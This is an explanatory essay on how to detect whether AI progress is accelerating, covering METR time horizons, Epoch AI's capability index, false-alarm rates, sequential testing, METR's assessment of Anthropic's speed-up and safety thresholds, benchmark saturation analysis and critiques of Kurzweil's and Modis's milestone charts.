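Data from more models has since strengthened the case for a speed-up. On METR's original tasks, the horizons of models released since 2024 doubled every 109 days, about twice as fast as the long-run trend. The doubling time is even shorter on Time Horizon 1.1, mostly because of the new tasks, though the essay treats this further drop as confirmation.

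Estimates of the break's timing and size vary widely. Epoch AI put the break in October 2024, with a 40% increase in pace. Korenblit, a data science student, refitted METR's results with a Bayesian model that allows for errors in the human task times. Korenblit included a piecewise fit, which *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had skipped because of the computing time it required. The break in this fit fell in early 2024, and the slope rose more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. But when Korenblit weighted the two curves by how well they predicted held-out data, the piecewise one got only 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

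### How often would the method raise a false alarm?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether piecewise regression could serve as a warning system. The method fits two joined lines to the frontier and raises an alarm if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a chosen factor. On real data up to late 2025, it found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2, so the method would not have raised an alarm.

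The paper then tested the method on artificial data. An example in the appendix has 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years. Each model is scored on a quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The tests varied the noise, the size of the acceleration, and the share of models that accelerated.

The method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

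In simulations without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been false alarms, caused by random scatter, that happened to coincide with a real acceleration. This could also explain why larger accelerations were not detected much sooner.

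Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and the method detects 90% of real accelerations (an assumed figure). Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 involve a real acceleration and produce 180 correct alarms. The other 800 produce 304 false alarms. Only 180 of the 484 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of acceleration from 20% to about 37%.

| False alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
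|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 3% |
| 38% | 37% | 4% |
| 54% | 29% | 5% |

Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. This conclusion depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, which is probably too high for a moderate acceleration, because the estimated ratio could easily fall just below the threshold, as it did for 2024.

The simulated noise is realistic for recent models but not for older ones. In the appendix's example, a typical model is off the trend by 0.05 capability units, or about a month of progress. Records since September 2024 have scattered around their line by about the same amount. The nine earlier records scattered by about six months of progress, so a change of pace would have been much harder to detect then. Actual records are also infrequent, with typically only one or two every two to three months.

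The paper calls its detection method "fairly ad hoc" and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. It suggests borrowing methods from sequential testing, a branch of statistics that controls the false alarm rate when analysts check the data repeatedly.

### What could have changed in 2024?

Reasoning models are the most obvious explanation, but they arrived together with other changes. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies let models use more compute while answering, trained them to write out their reasoning, and used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks. The trend alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

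Progress also sped up among models without reasoning, starting before September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. A line through the nine records of that year has a slope of 10.8 points a year, closer to the reasoning models' 14 than to the overall average of 6. Reasoning can't fully explain the speed-up, unless the earlier part of this rise was only a recovery from the pause after GPT-4.

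Reinforcement learning fits the timing better, because companies could have used it to improve programming and tool use before they released models that reason at length. METR suggested in its first paper that it might explain the faster growth since 2024. The gain could be a one-time result of easy improvements, but METR thought reinforcement learning was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that the boost will fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they use, so outsiders cannot check when the expansion began.

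AI assistance with research, the usual reason for expecting an acceleration, probably contributed little, because the best 2024 model METR measured had a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

A change in the mix of benchmarks could also have produced part of the break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists 17 benchmarks released by November 2023 and 22 released from April 2024 onwards, with none in between. Many of the newer ones test programming, mathematics or multi-step reasoning, the skills that companies were working hardest to improve. If these tests gave such skills more weight in the index, the index would have started rising faster around the time of the estimated break, even if overall progress had been steady.

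METR's horizons have a different weakness in the same period. The longest horizon rose from under 9 minutes in spring 2024 to about 30 minutes in October. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones, so a small gain in ability could have produced a large gain in the horizon. This may have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast once horizons reached several hours.

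The two indices are only partly independent. METR's tasks are not among the benchmarks in the paper's tables, and METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates it from models' scores. Their agreement is therefore less likely to come from an error specific to one method. But both indices cover many of the same models, so an unusually strong GPT-4 followed by a quiet year would create a bend in both. Both also give a lot of weight to programming and other work with checkable answers, so the evidence for a faster pace since 2024 is strongest for work that companies can most easily train and test models on.

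## Can an acceleration be recognised while it is happening?

The 2024 acceleration became clear only after more than a year of further releases. In spring 2026, a high score from a single new model again raised the question of whether progress had sped up. The stakes were higher this time because the suspected cause was AI speeding up AI research. One high score is consistent with several explanations, and only results from later models can distinguish between them.

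### One high score

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Mythos at about six months of progress in two on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Another analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimates a larger jump. But on Epoch AI's scale, an outside estimate of about 161 points put Mythos roughly on trend.

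The two measurements were not independent. One of Todd's readers pointed out that the estimate of 161 came from Anthropic's own scores, which the writer Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale. The charts may also disagree partly because they compared Mythos with different models. Anthropic's chart used the company's own earlier models, which had been behind the leaders on the ECI, so Mythos could be far above Anthropic's trend and still close to the industry's.

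METR's time horizons could not confirm or rule out an acceleration. Todd expected from the AECI score that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite. Understanding AI had already warned after Opus 4.6 that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact for the same reason.

### Four explanations and what they predicted

Todd considered four explanations:

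- **Chance.** One model's score is uncertain, and a single point should barely move a trend.
- **A one-off rise in training compute.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.
- **General agent skills.** Once a model can plan and correct its errors over weeks of work, it may need little more to work for months. A reader objected that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well still can't lead a project lasting years.
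- **AI-assisted research.** Anthropic's researchers might have become so productive that the company was now progressing three times as fast.

These explanations predict different results for the next model. Suppose AECI normally rises by 15 points a year, or 2.5 points in two months, and Mythos gained 7.5 points instead. Another model follows two months later:

| Explanation | Next model's expected gain | Trend after that |
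|---|---|---|
| Chance (Mythos's score was 5 points too high) | −2.5 points | Back on the old line |
| One-off rise in compute | 2.5 points or less | No steeper than before |
| General agent skills | About 7.5 points on agent tasks, less on others | Steeper on agent tasks |
| AI-assisted research | About 7.5 points or more | Steeper on most tests |

Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Research also needs compute, so Todd estimated that 1.6 times the productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the speed of progress.

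Revenue growth was another sign of acceleration, but a misleading one. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over the longer run, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The growth rate of their combined revenue rises as the faster-growing company's share increases, even if each company keeps growing at the same rate.

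One of the five indicators Todd suggested watching was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. By 9 June, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models had reached about 161.7 points, barely below Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 that day, and neither of the leading July models beat it. The best public models therefore showed almost no sign of a new acceleration.

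### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR had access to non-public evidence. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

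METR did not try the unreleased models, but it saw their benchmark scores and could date each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access. These dates put released and unreleased models on one timeline (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so changes in the delay before public release do not distort the slope.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. In its main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several figures describe the uncertainty:

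| Analysis | Pace relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark results alone are therefore consistent with either a near-tripling of the pace or almost no change. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

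The overall judgment also rests on evidence that readers can't see. METR reports that it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's small team of evaluators was unsure and not unanimous, so an outsider has to decide how far to trust the majority's view.

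### A jump, a steeper slope or both?

With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The newer, unreleased internal models lie too high to fit that explanation. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

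A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. METR's own line rises by about 29 points a year, about 1.9 times the implied pace of about 15 before October 2025. For every year of forecasting, the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 adds up to about three months of progress at the old pace. dprkay also warned that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

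### What caused the change?

A measured change of slope doesn't show what caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

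The evidence for the 80% is much weaker than that for a faster pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, however, and METR gave the results little weight. Faster individual work also may not speed up research by as much, because an experiment that takes an hour to write instead of a day may still have to wait a week for compute.

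Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for this account to be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and compute growth is unchanged, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supplied two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
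2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staying at the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is a factor of ten.

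Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a factor of ten is about six times Greenblatt's estimate from the spring. Either AI's usefulness to researchers rose extremely quickly in half a year, the spring estimate was far too low, or something else contributed to the speed-up.

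In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

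In the first version of his article, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out strong versions of the compute-bottleneck argument. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme version. He also added an exception in case hiring or compute for experiments had also sped up.

That exception is the basis of a reply by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In the model he uses,

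software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With compute fixed, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows in step with labour, tripling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand compute in this way, which would put AI's share of the acceleration below half, but the incentive doesn't prove that the company did so. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the gain from that compute.

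Another sceptic, the blogger nostalgebraist, doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the break. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration of the ECI frontier came from OpenAI's models, which sped up when the company began large-scale training for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. On this view, Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later. A delayed boost from reasoning would leave Anthropic's slope at its new level, whereas growing help from AI should make it steeper still and speed up other companies that use AI in the same way.

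Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmark progress carries over to real research. He extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon for frontier models to 1 September and got 26.7 hours. By his comparison, OpenAI's figures for its models' internal work imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's imply about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation predicts. METR's estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, so these data don't contradict it, but they are a reason not to read it as a doubling of progress on research in general.

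### The price of waiting

More releases would resolve much of this, but waiting for them has drawbacks. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. After each release, the analyst calculates how many times more likely the observed gain is under the new pace than under the old one, and multiplies a running ratio by the result.

Suppose a company completes a model every two months. The old pace predicts a gain of 2.5 points each time, a doubled pace predicts 5, and the typical error is 2.5. Each release then multiplies the running ratio by

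e^(0.4 × (gain − 3.75)).

A gain of 5 points multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 1.65, and a gain of 2.5 points multiplies them by 0.61. The 7.5-point gain in the Mythos example multiplies them by 4.5. Someone who had put the chance of an acceleration at 20% would raise it to 53% after seeing that one model.

The analyst declares an acceleration when the ratio reaches a chosen limit. If it falls to one divided by that limit, the analyst concludes that nothing has changed and starts again from 1. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait:

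| Limit | Average wait after a real doubling | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 months | 4 years |
| 9 | 10 months | 14 years |
| 19 | 14 months | 39 years |

With a limit of 4, Mythos alone would have triggered the test. Raising the limit to 19 would allow a company progressing at double speed to make 28 months' worth of normal progress before the test was triggered.

These waits are optimistic. If the typical error were 5 points, the wait at a limit of 19 would be about four years. The test also assumes that the old pace is known. Piecewise regression, which has to estimate it, gave far more false alarms in Epoch AI's simulations. A test built to detect a doubling can also miss a smaller change. At 1.3 times the old pace, the average gain would be 3.25 points, below the break-even value of 3.75, so the test would usually miss the change.

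One more release can still be very informative about whether a high score was luck. If Mythos had scored 5 points too high by luck, the next model would on average have scored 2.5 points lower than Mythos. That would multiply the ratio by 0.08, reducing it from 4.5 to 0.4.

How long to wait depends on the costs of the two mistakes. A precaution makes sense once the probability of an acceleration exceeds

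cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing a real one).

If missing a real acceleration would be four times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of an acceleration exceeds 20%. The threshold rises to 80% if a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss. A company could therefore reasonably tighten its monitoring after one surprising model but wait for several more before stopping a training run, because stopping a run unnecessarily does more harm than unnecessary monitoring.

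### Thresholds written as multiples of past progress

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether AI progress is accelerating. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum threshold of this kind so that outsiders can compare companies and check their claims. Their procedure is to put AI progress on a scale, determine a baseline trend, and judge whether a new model departs from that trend. They base the threshold on observed progress rather than expected harm because automated research could make many different risks worse.

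The baseline matters as much as the new model. The next table compares an invented current pace of 28 points a year with several trends from the ECI:

| Baseline | Points a year | Current pace as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, March 2023 – February 2025 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| All records, December 2021 – December 2025 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 2.0 |
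| Records from April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 1.8 |

Depending on the baseline, the same pace can be well above a threshold of two or just below it. Under Anthropic's wording, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which gives the lowest multiple, but the wording doesn't specify when AI began to contribute much. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, METR's figure of 29 points a year would be 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9.

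Even accounts of METR's result differ on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the 19 months to October 2025, whereas Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months. The news agency AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A baseline that moves forward each year would be a poor choice for a threshold. If the pace rose by 50% every year, it would never be double the previous year's, although after four years it would be about five times the original.

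Comparing a single model with a fixed baseline requires allowing for error. Suppose a model appears four months after its predecessor and scores 9 points higher, when the baseline predicts a gain of 5. With a typical error of 2.5 points, a gain at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time under the old pace. After only two months, a model exactly on a trend twice as fast would be just 2.5 points above the baseline, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 16% of the time. More frequent releases therefore make each model weaker evidence, and testing models one at a time could miss an acceleration that several together would reveal.

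Anthropic's reports show how much can depend on a small difference near a threshold. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

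In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

A threshold that counts expected progress lets a company act before enough releases have accumulated for the sequential test, which avoids much of the wait. But outsiders can't check the expectation, because the forecasts were among the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates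 compute. Regular figures on AI's share of the research and on compute allocation would help outsiders test the claim about the acceleration's cause without waiting for the next model.

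## What can the dates of achievements show without scores?

Many AI milestones come with a date but no score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The two wins share no common scale, but an analyst can still measure waiting times, such as the 19 years between them or the time from a benchmark's launch to its saturation. If the waits keep shrinking, progress may be speeding up. But they can also seem to shrink when the pace is constant, because the longest recent waits haven't ended yet, so they aren't counted.

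### Waits that are not over

Suppose every benchmark takes between one and five years to saturate, and all lifespans in that range are equally likely. The average is then 3 years. An analyst collects the benchmarks that have already saturated and sorts them by launch date:

| Launched | Share saturated so far | Average lifespan of the saturated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years ago | 100% | 3.0 years |
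| 4 years ago | 75% | 2.5 years |
| 3 years ago | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 2 years ago | 25% | 1.5 years |

A benchmark launched two years ago can only be in this sample if it lasted less than two years, so the average lifespan for its group is 1.5 years. Lifespans seem to have halved, although neither the benchmarks nor the pace of AI has changed. Statisticians call this right truncation, because the sample contains only finished cases and so lacks the slow ones. The observation that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years has this weakness if it comes mainly from benchmarks that have already saturated.

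The problem is milder if the analyst also knows which benchmarks have not saturated. If a two-year-old benchmark still separates the leading models, its lifespan is censored, meaning that the analyst knows it is more than two years but not how much more. An exam that no model has passed yet also gives a censored observation, as does the time since the most recent achievement of any kind.

### Keeping the unfinished cases

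Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles censored waits. It developed largely in medicine and engineering, where a study usually ends before every patient has died or every machine has failed. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. For each age, it takes the cases that had lasted that long and were still under observation, and calculates the share that ended at that age.

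Suppose researchers launched four benchmarks one year ago, four more two years ago, and so on back to five years ago. In each group, the four lifespans are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 years. Ten of the 20 benchmarks have saturated so far.

| Age | Unsaturated and observed until then | Saturated at that age | Estimated share that lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 16 | 4 | 12/16 = 75% |
| 2.5 years | 9 | 3 | 75% × 6/9 = 50% |
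| 3.5 years | 4 | 2 | 50% × 2/4 = 25% |
| 4.5 years | 1 | 1 | 25% × 0/1 = 0% |

The first row leaves out the four newest benchmarks because they are less than 1.5 years old. A benchmark launched three years ago that has not saturated counts in the first two rows but not in later ones. The average lifespan is the area under the resulting curve, 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 years, which is correct. Averaging only the ten benchmarks that have saturated would give 2.5 years, and including the others as if they had saturated today would give 2.25.

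An analyst can check whether the pace has changed by comparing groups of benchmarks at the same age. In this example, a quarter of the benchmarks had saturated within two years in every group at least that old. If progress had sped up, the share would be higher in the newer groups.

A list of only saturated benchmarks still allows a weaker comparison. Half of the benchmarks that saturated within three years did so within two, and this holds for each of the three oldest groups. But the list doesn't show how many benchmarks remain unsaturated, so it can't be used to calculate an average lifespan.

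The method assumes that observation does not stop for reasons related to the outcome. AI benchmarks probably violate this assumption, because developers often stop reporting scores on a nearly saturated test. Its saturation may then go unrecorded, which would make the estimated lifespans too long. The estimates for long lifespans also rest on very few cases, and the last row in the example depends on a single benchmark.

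### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on saturation. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, aged 1 to 114 months. Most candidates came from widely cited papers or from 61 reports in which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba described their models. Akhtar and colleagues kept benchmarks with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. Benchmarks from company reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports.

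They define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation, they calculate

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 when the gap between them is much larger than chance would produce. Values of at least 0.7 count as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. For example, five models that all scored 30% would get an index of 1.

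By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Larger tests were less saturated, but that result follows partly from the formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.79 for a test with 400 questions and 0.32 for one with 10,000, because the standard error shrinks as a test grows. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but the result doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

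The formula also replaces the number of questions with its square root, an unusual choice meant to keep very large tests from dominating the results, so 400 questions count as 20. With the actual number, the index for the 400-question test would be 0.01 instead of 0.79. Using the actual number for all 60 benchmarks left the ranking similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline count of 29.

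The effect of age is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. If the three age groups were equally large, the 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a regression on all the recorded properties. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four benchmarks were private.

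The study observed each benchmark once, so it did not measure how long benchmarks last before they saturate. If saturation is permanent and lifespans have not changed over time, however, the share of benchmarks saturated at a given age is the share that last no longer than that. Under these assumptions, more than 40% of benchmarks would saturate within two years, and almost half would last more than five.

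The sample probably makes old benchmarks look longer-lasting than they were. Developers tend to abandon saturated tests, and Akhtar and colleagues excluded benchmarks without current leaderboards, so the old ones included are disproportionately those that remained useful. Newer benchmarks may also actually be saturating faster. Following each benchmark from its launch would separate the two explanations.

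### The "Countdown to Singularity"

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to measure progress across all of history from dates alone. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" shows how long ago each milestone happened, from the origin of life to the computer, and how much time passed before the next one. On two logarithmic axes, the points fall near a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking towards the present. Kurzweil expects this acceleration to lead to the "Singularity", a transformation around 2045 that is difficult to see beyond.

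Much of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from 13 lists into 28 milestones. He treated all milestones as equally important and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore

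complexity added = constant / time until the next milestone.

Milestones that follow each other quickly count as large jumps in complexity by definition. The most recent milestone has no complexity value yet, because the next one hasn't happened.

Modis then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to these values, and the S-curve fitted slightly better. Its midpoint fell around 1990, which would mean that change was about to slow down. Four years later, in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take either fit seriously.

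Both men have had to defend their choice of events. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends merely connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil argues that 15 independent lists show the same acceleration, so it can't come from one author's preferences.

Modis, who had assembled most of those lists, objected that they were not independent. He had written one himself and added the dates to another, by the biochemist Paul Boyer. Both were heavily influenced by the other twelve. One of the others came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil had also counted an average of 13 of the lists as an additional source. Only one list, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates.

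The pattern has some outside support. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* compares Kurzweil's series with a separate list by Panov, which counts transitions per year instead of years per transition, and finds a mirror image of the same curve. But even independent authors can make the same error, and averaging their lists won't remove it.

### Why recent events crowd together

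One such shared error is that people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but an event's chance of being on a list falls in proportion to its age. An event 1,000 years ago is then a tenth as likely to appear as one 100 years ago. There are ten times as many years between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 10 and 100, so the two periods supply the same number of entries. With three entries for each factor of ten, a typical list would look like this:

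| Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 536 |
| 464 | 249 |
| 215 | 115 |
| 100 | 54 |
| 46 | 25 |
| 22 | 12 |

The gaps between events shrink in proportion to the events' age, so they form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even though events in this example happen at a constant rate.

The same rule would have produced an acceleration towards 1500 in a list written in 1500, whereas a real acceleration would have the same endpoint whenever the list was written. We can't use the distant past to distinguish the two. Agriculture began about 10,000 years ago, so moving the chart's endpoint from 2005 to 2045 changes the time between them by only 0.4%. All the information about the endpoint comes from the last few events, where the choice of entries is most subjective.

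Sagan's list shows how strongly a record's format can determine the spacing of its entries. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so that a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to fill the available time slots one after another, and the dates support this. Fifteen consecutive entries, from the first worms to the first hominids, are roughly one calendar day apart, and the last eleven are roughly one second apart. More than half of the 47 entries are therefore spaced by the calendar's units.

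Modis's way of combining the lists can add to the effect. He grouped the dates into time intervals that widen towards the past, each chosen to contain one cluster of events. If the intervals widen by a constant factor, the spacing between the resulting milestones will widen by about the same factor.

There are good reasons to think that technological change has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but a list of memorable events can't measure by how much. A chronology of AI has the same weakness if it has one entry for most years before 2010 and one for every month of 2026. A fairer list would apply a fixed rule to every period, such as recording the first system to beat the human champion at each of 50 games chosen in advance, and would include the games that people still win.

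### Forecasts from milestone lists

In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart and found that the Singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a trend can be extended only if time is on a linear axis, and that the charts were meant to show only that there had been an acceleration.

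He was right about the axis. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the step from 100 years ago to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 1, and the present is infinitely far away. A straight line continued on such a chart implies infinitely many milestones before today, whatever today's date is, so the chart doesn't support 2045 either.

Modis's curves at least gave testable predictions. After the Internet, which he dates to 1995, the exponential curve put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve put the next one around 2033. In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that none of the exponential curve's three milestones had appeared, which favoured the S-curve.

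In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) includes AI in a new list of 14 milestones that begins with the domestication of fire. The last milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which he dates to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted. Someone else could have listed social media as a separate milestone around 2008 and counted it as a correct prediction of the exponential.

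Modis again concludes from the new list that change is near its maximum rate, with the next milestone due around 2050. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If he had dated AI to 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet drew wide attention to neural networks, the last gap would have been 17 years, which would have looked like renewed acceleration. The fitted peak also lies just beyond the last data point, where an S-curve is hardest to locate.

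Modis reports an R² of 0.98 as evidence of a good fit, although in 2006 he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on the same statistic. His R² mostly reflects the last few milestones, because the complexity values for the earlier ones are close to zero.

### How unusual is a sudden jump?

An achievement can also be surprising because it came much earlier than expected. The research group AI Impacts measures such surprises in years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years.

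Subtracting the elapsed time matters for records with long gaps. If a field has no reported results for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the jump is zero.

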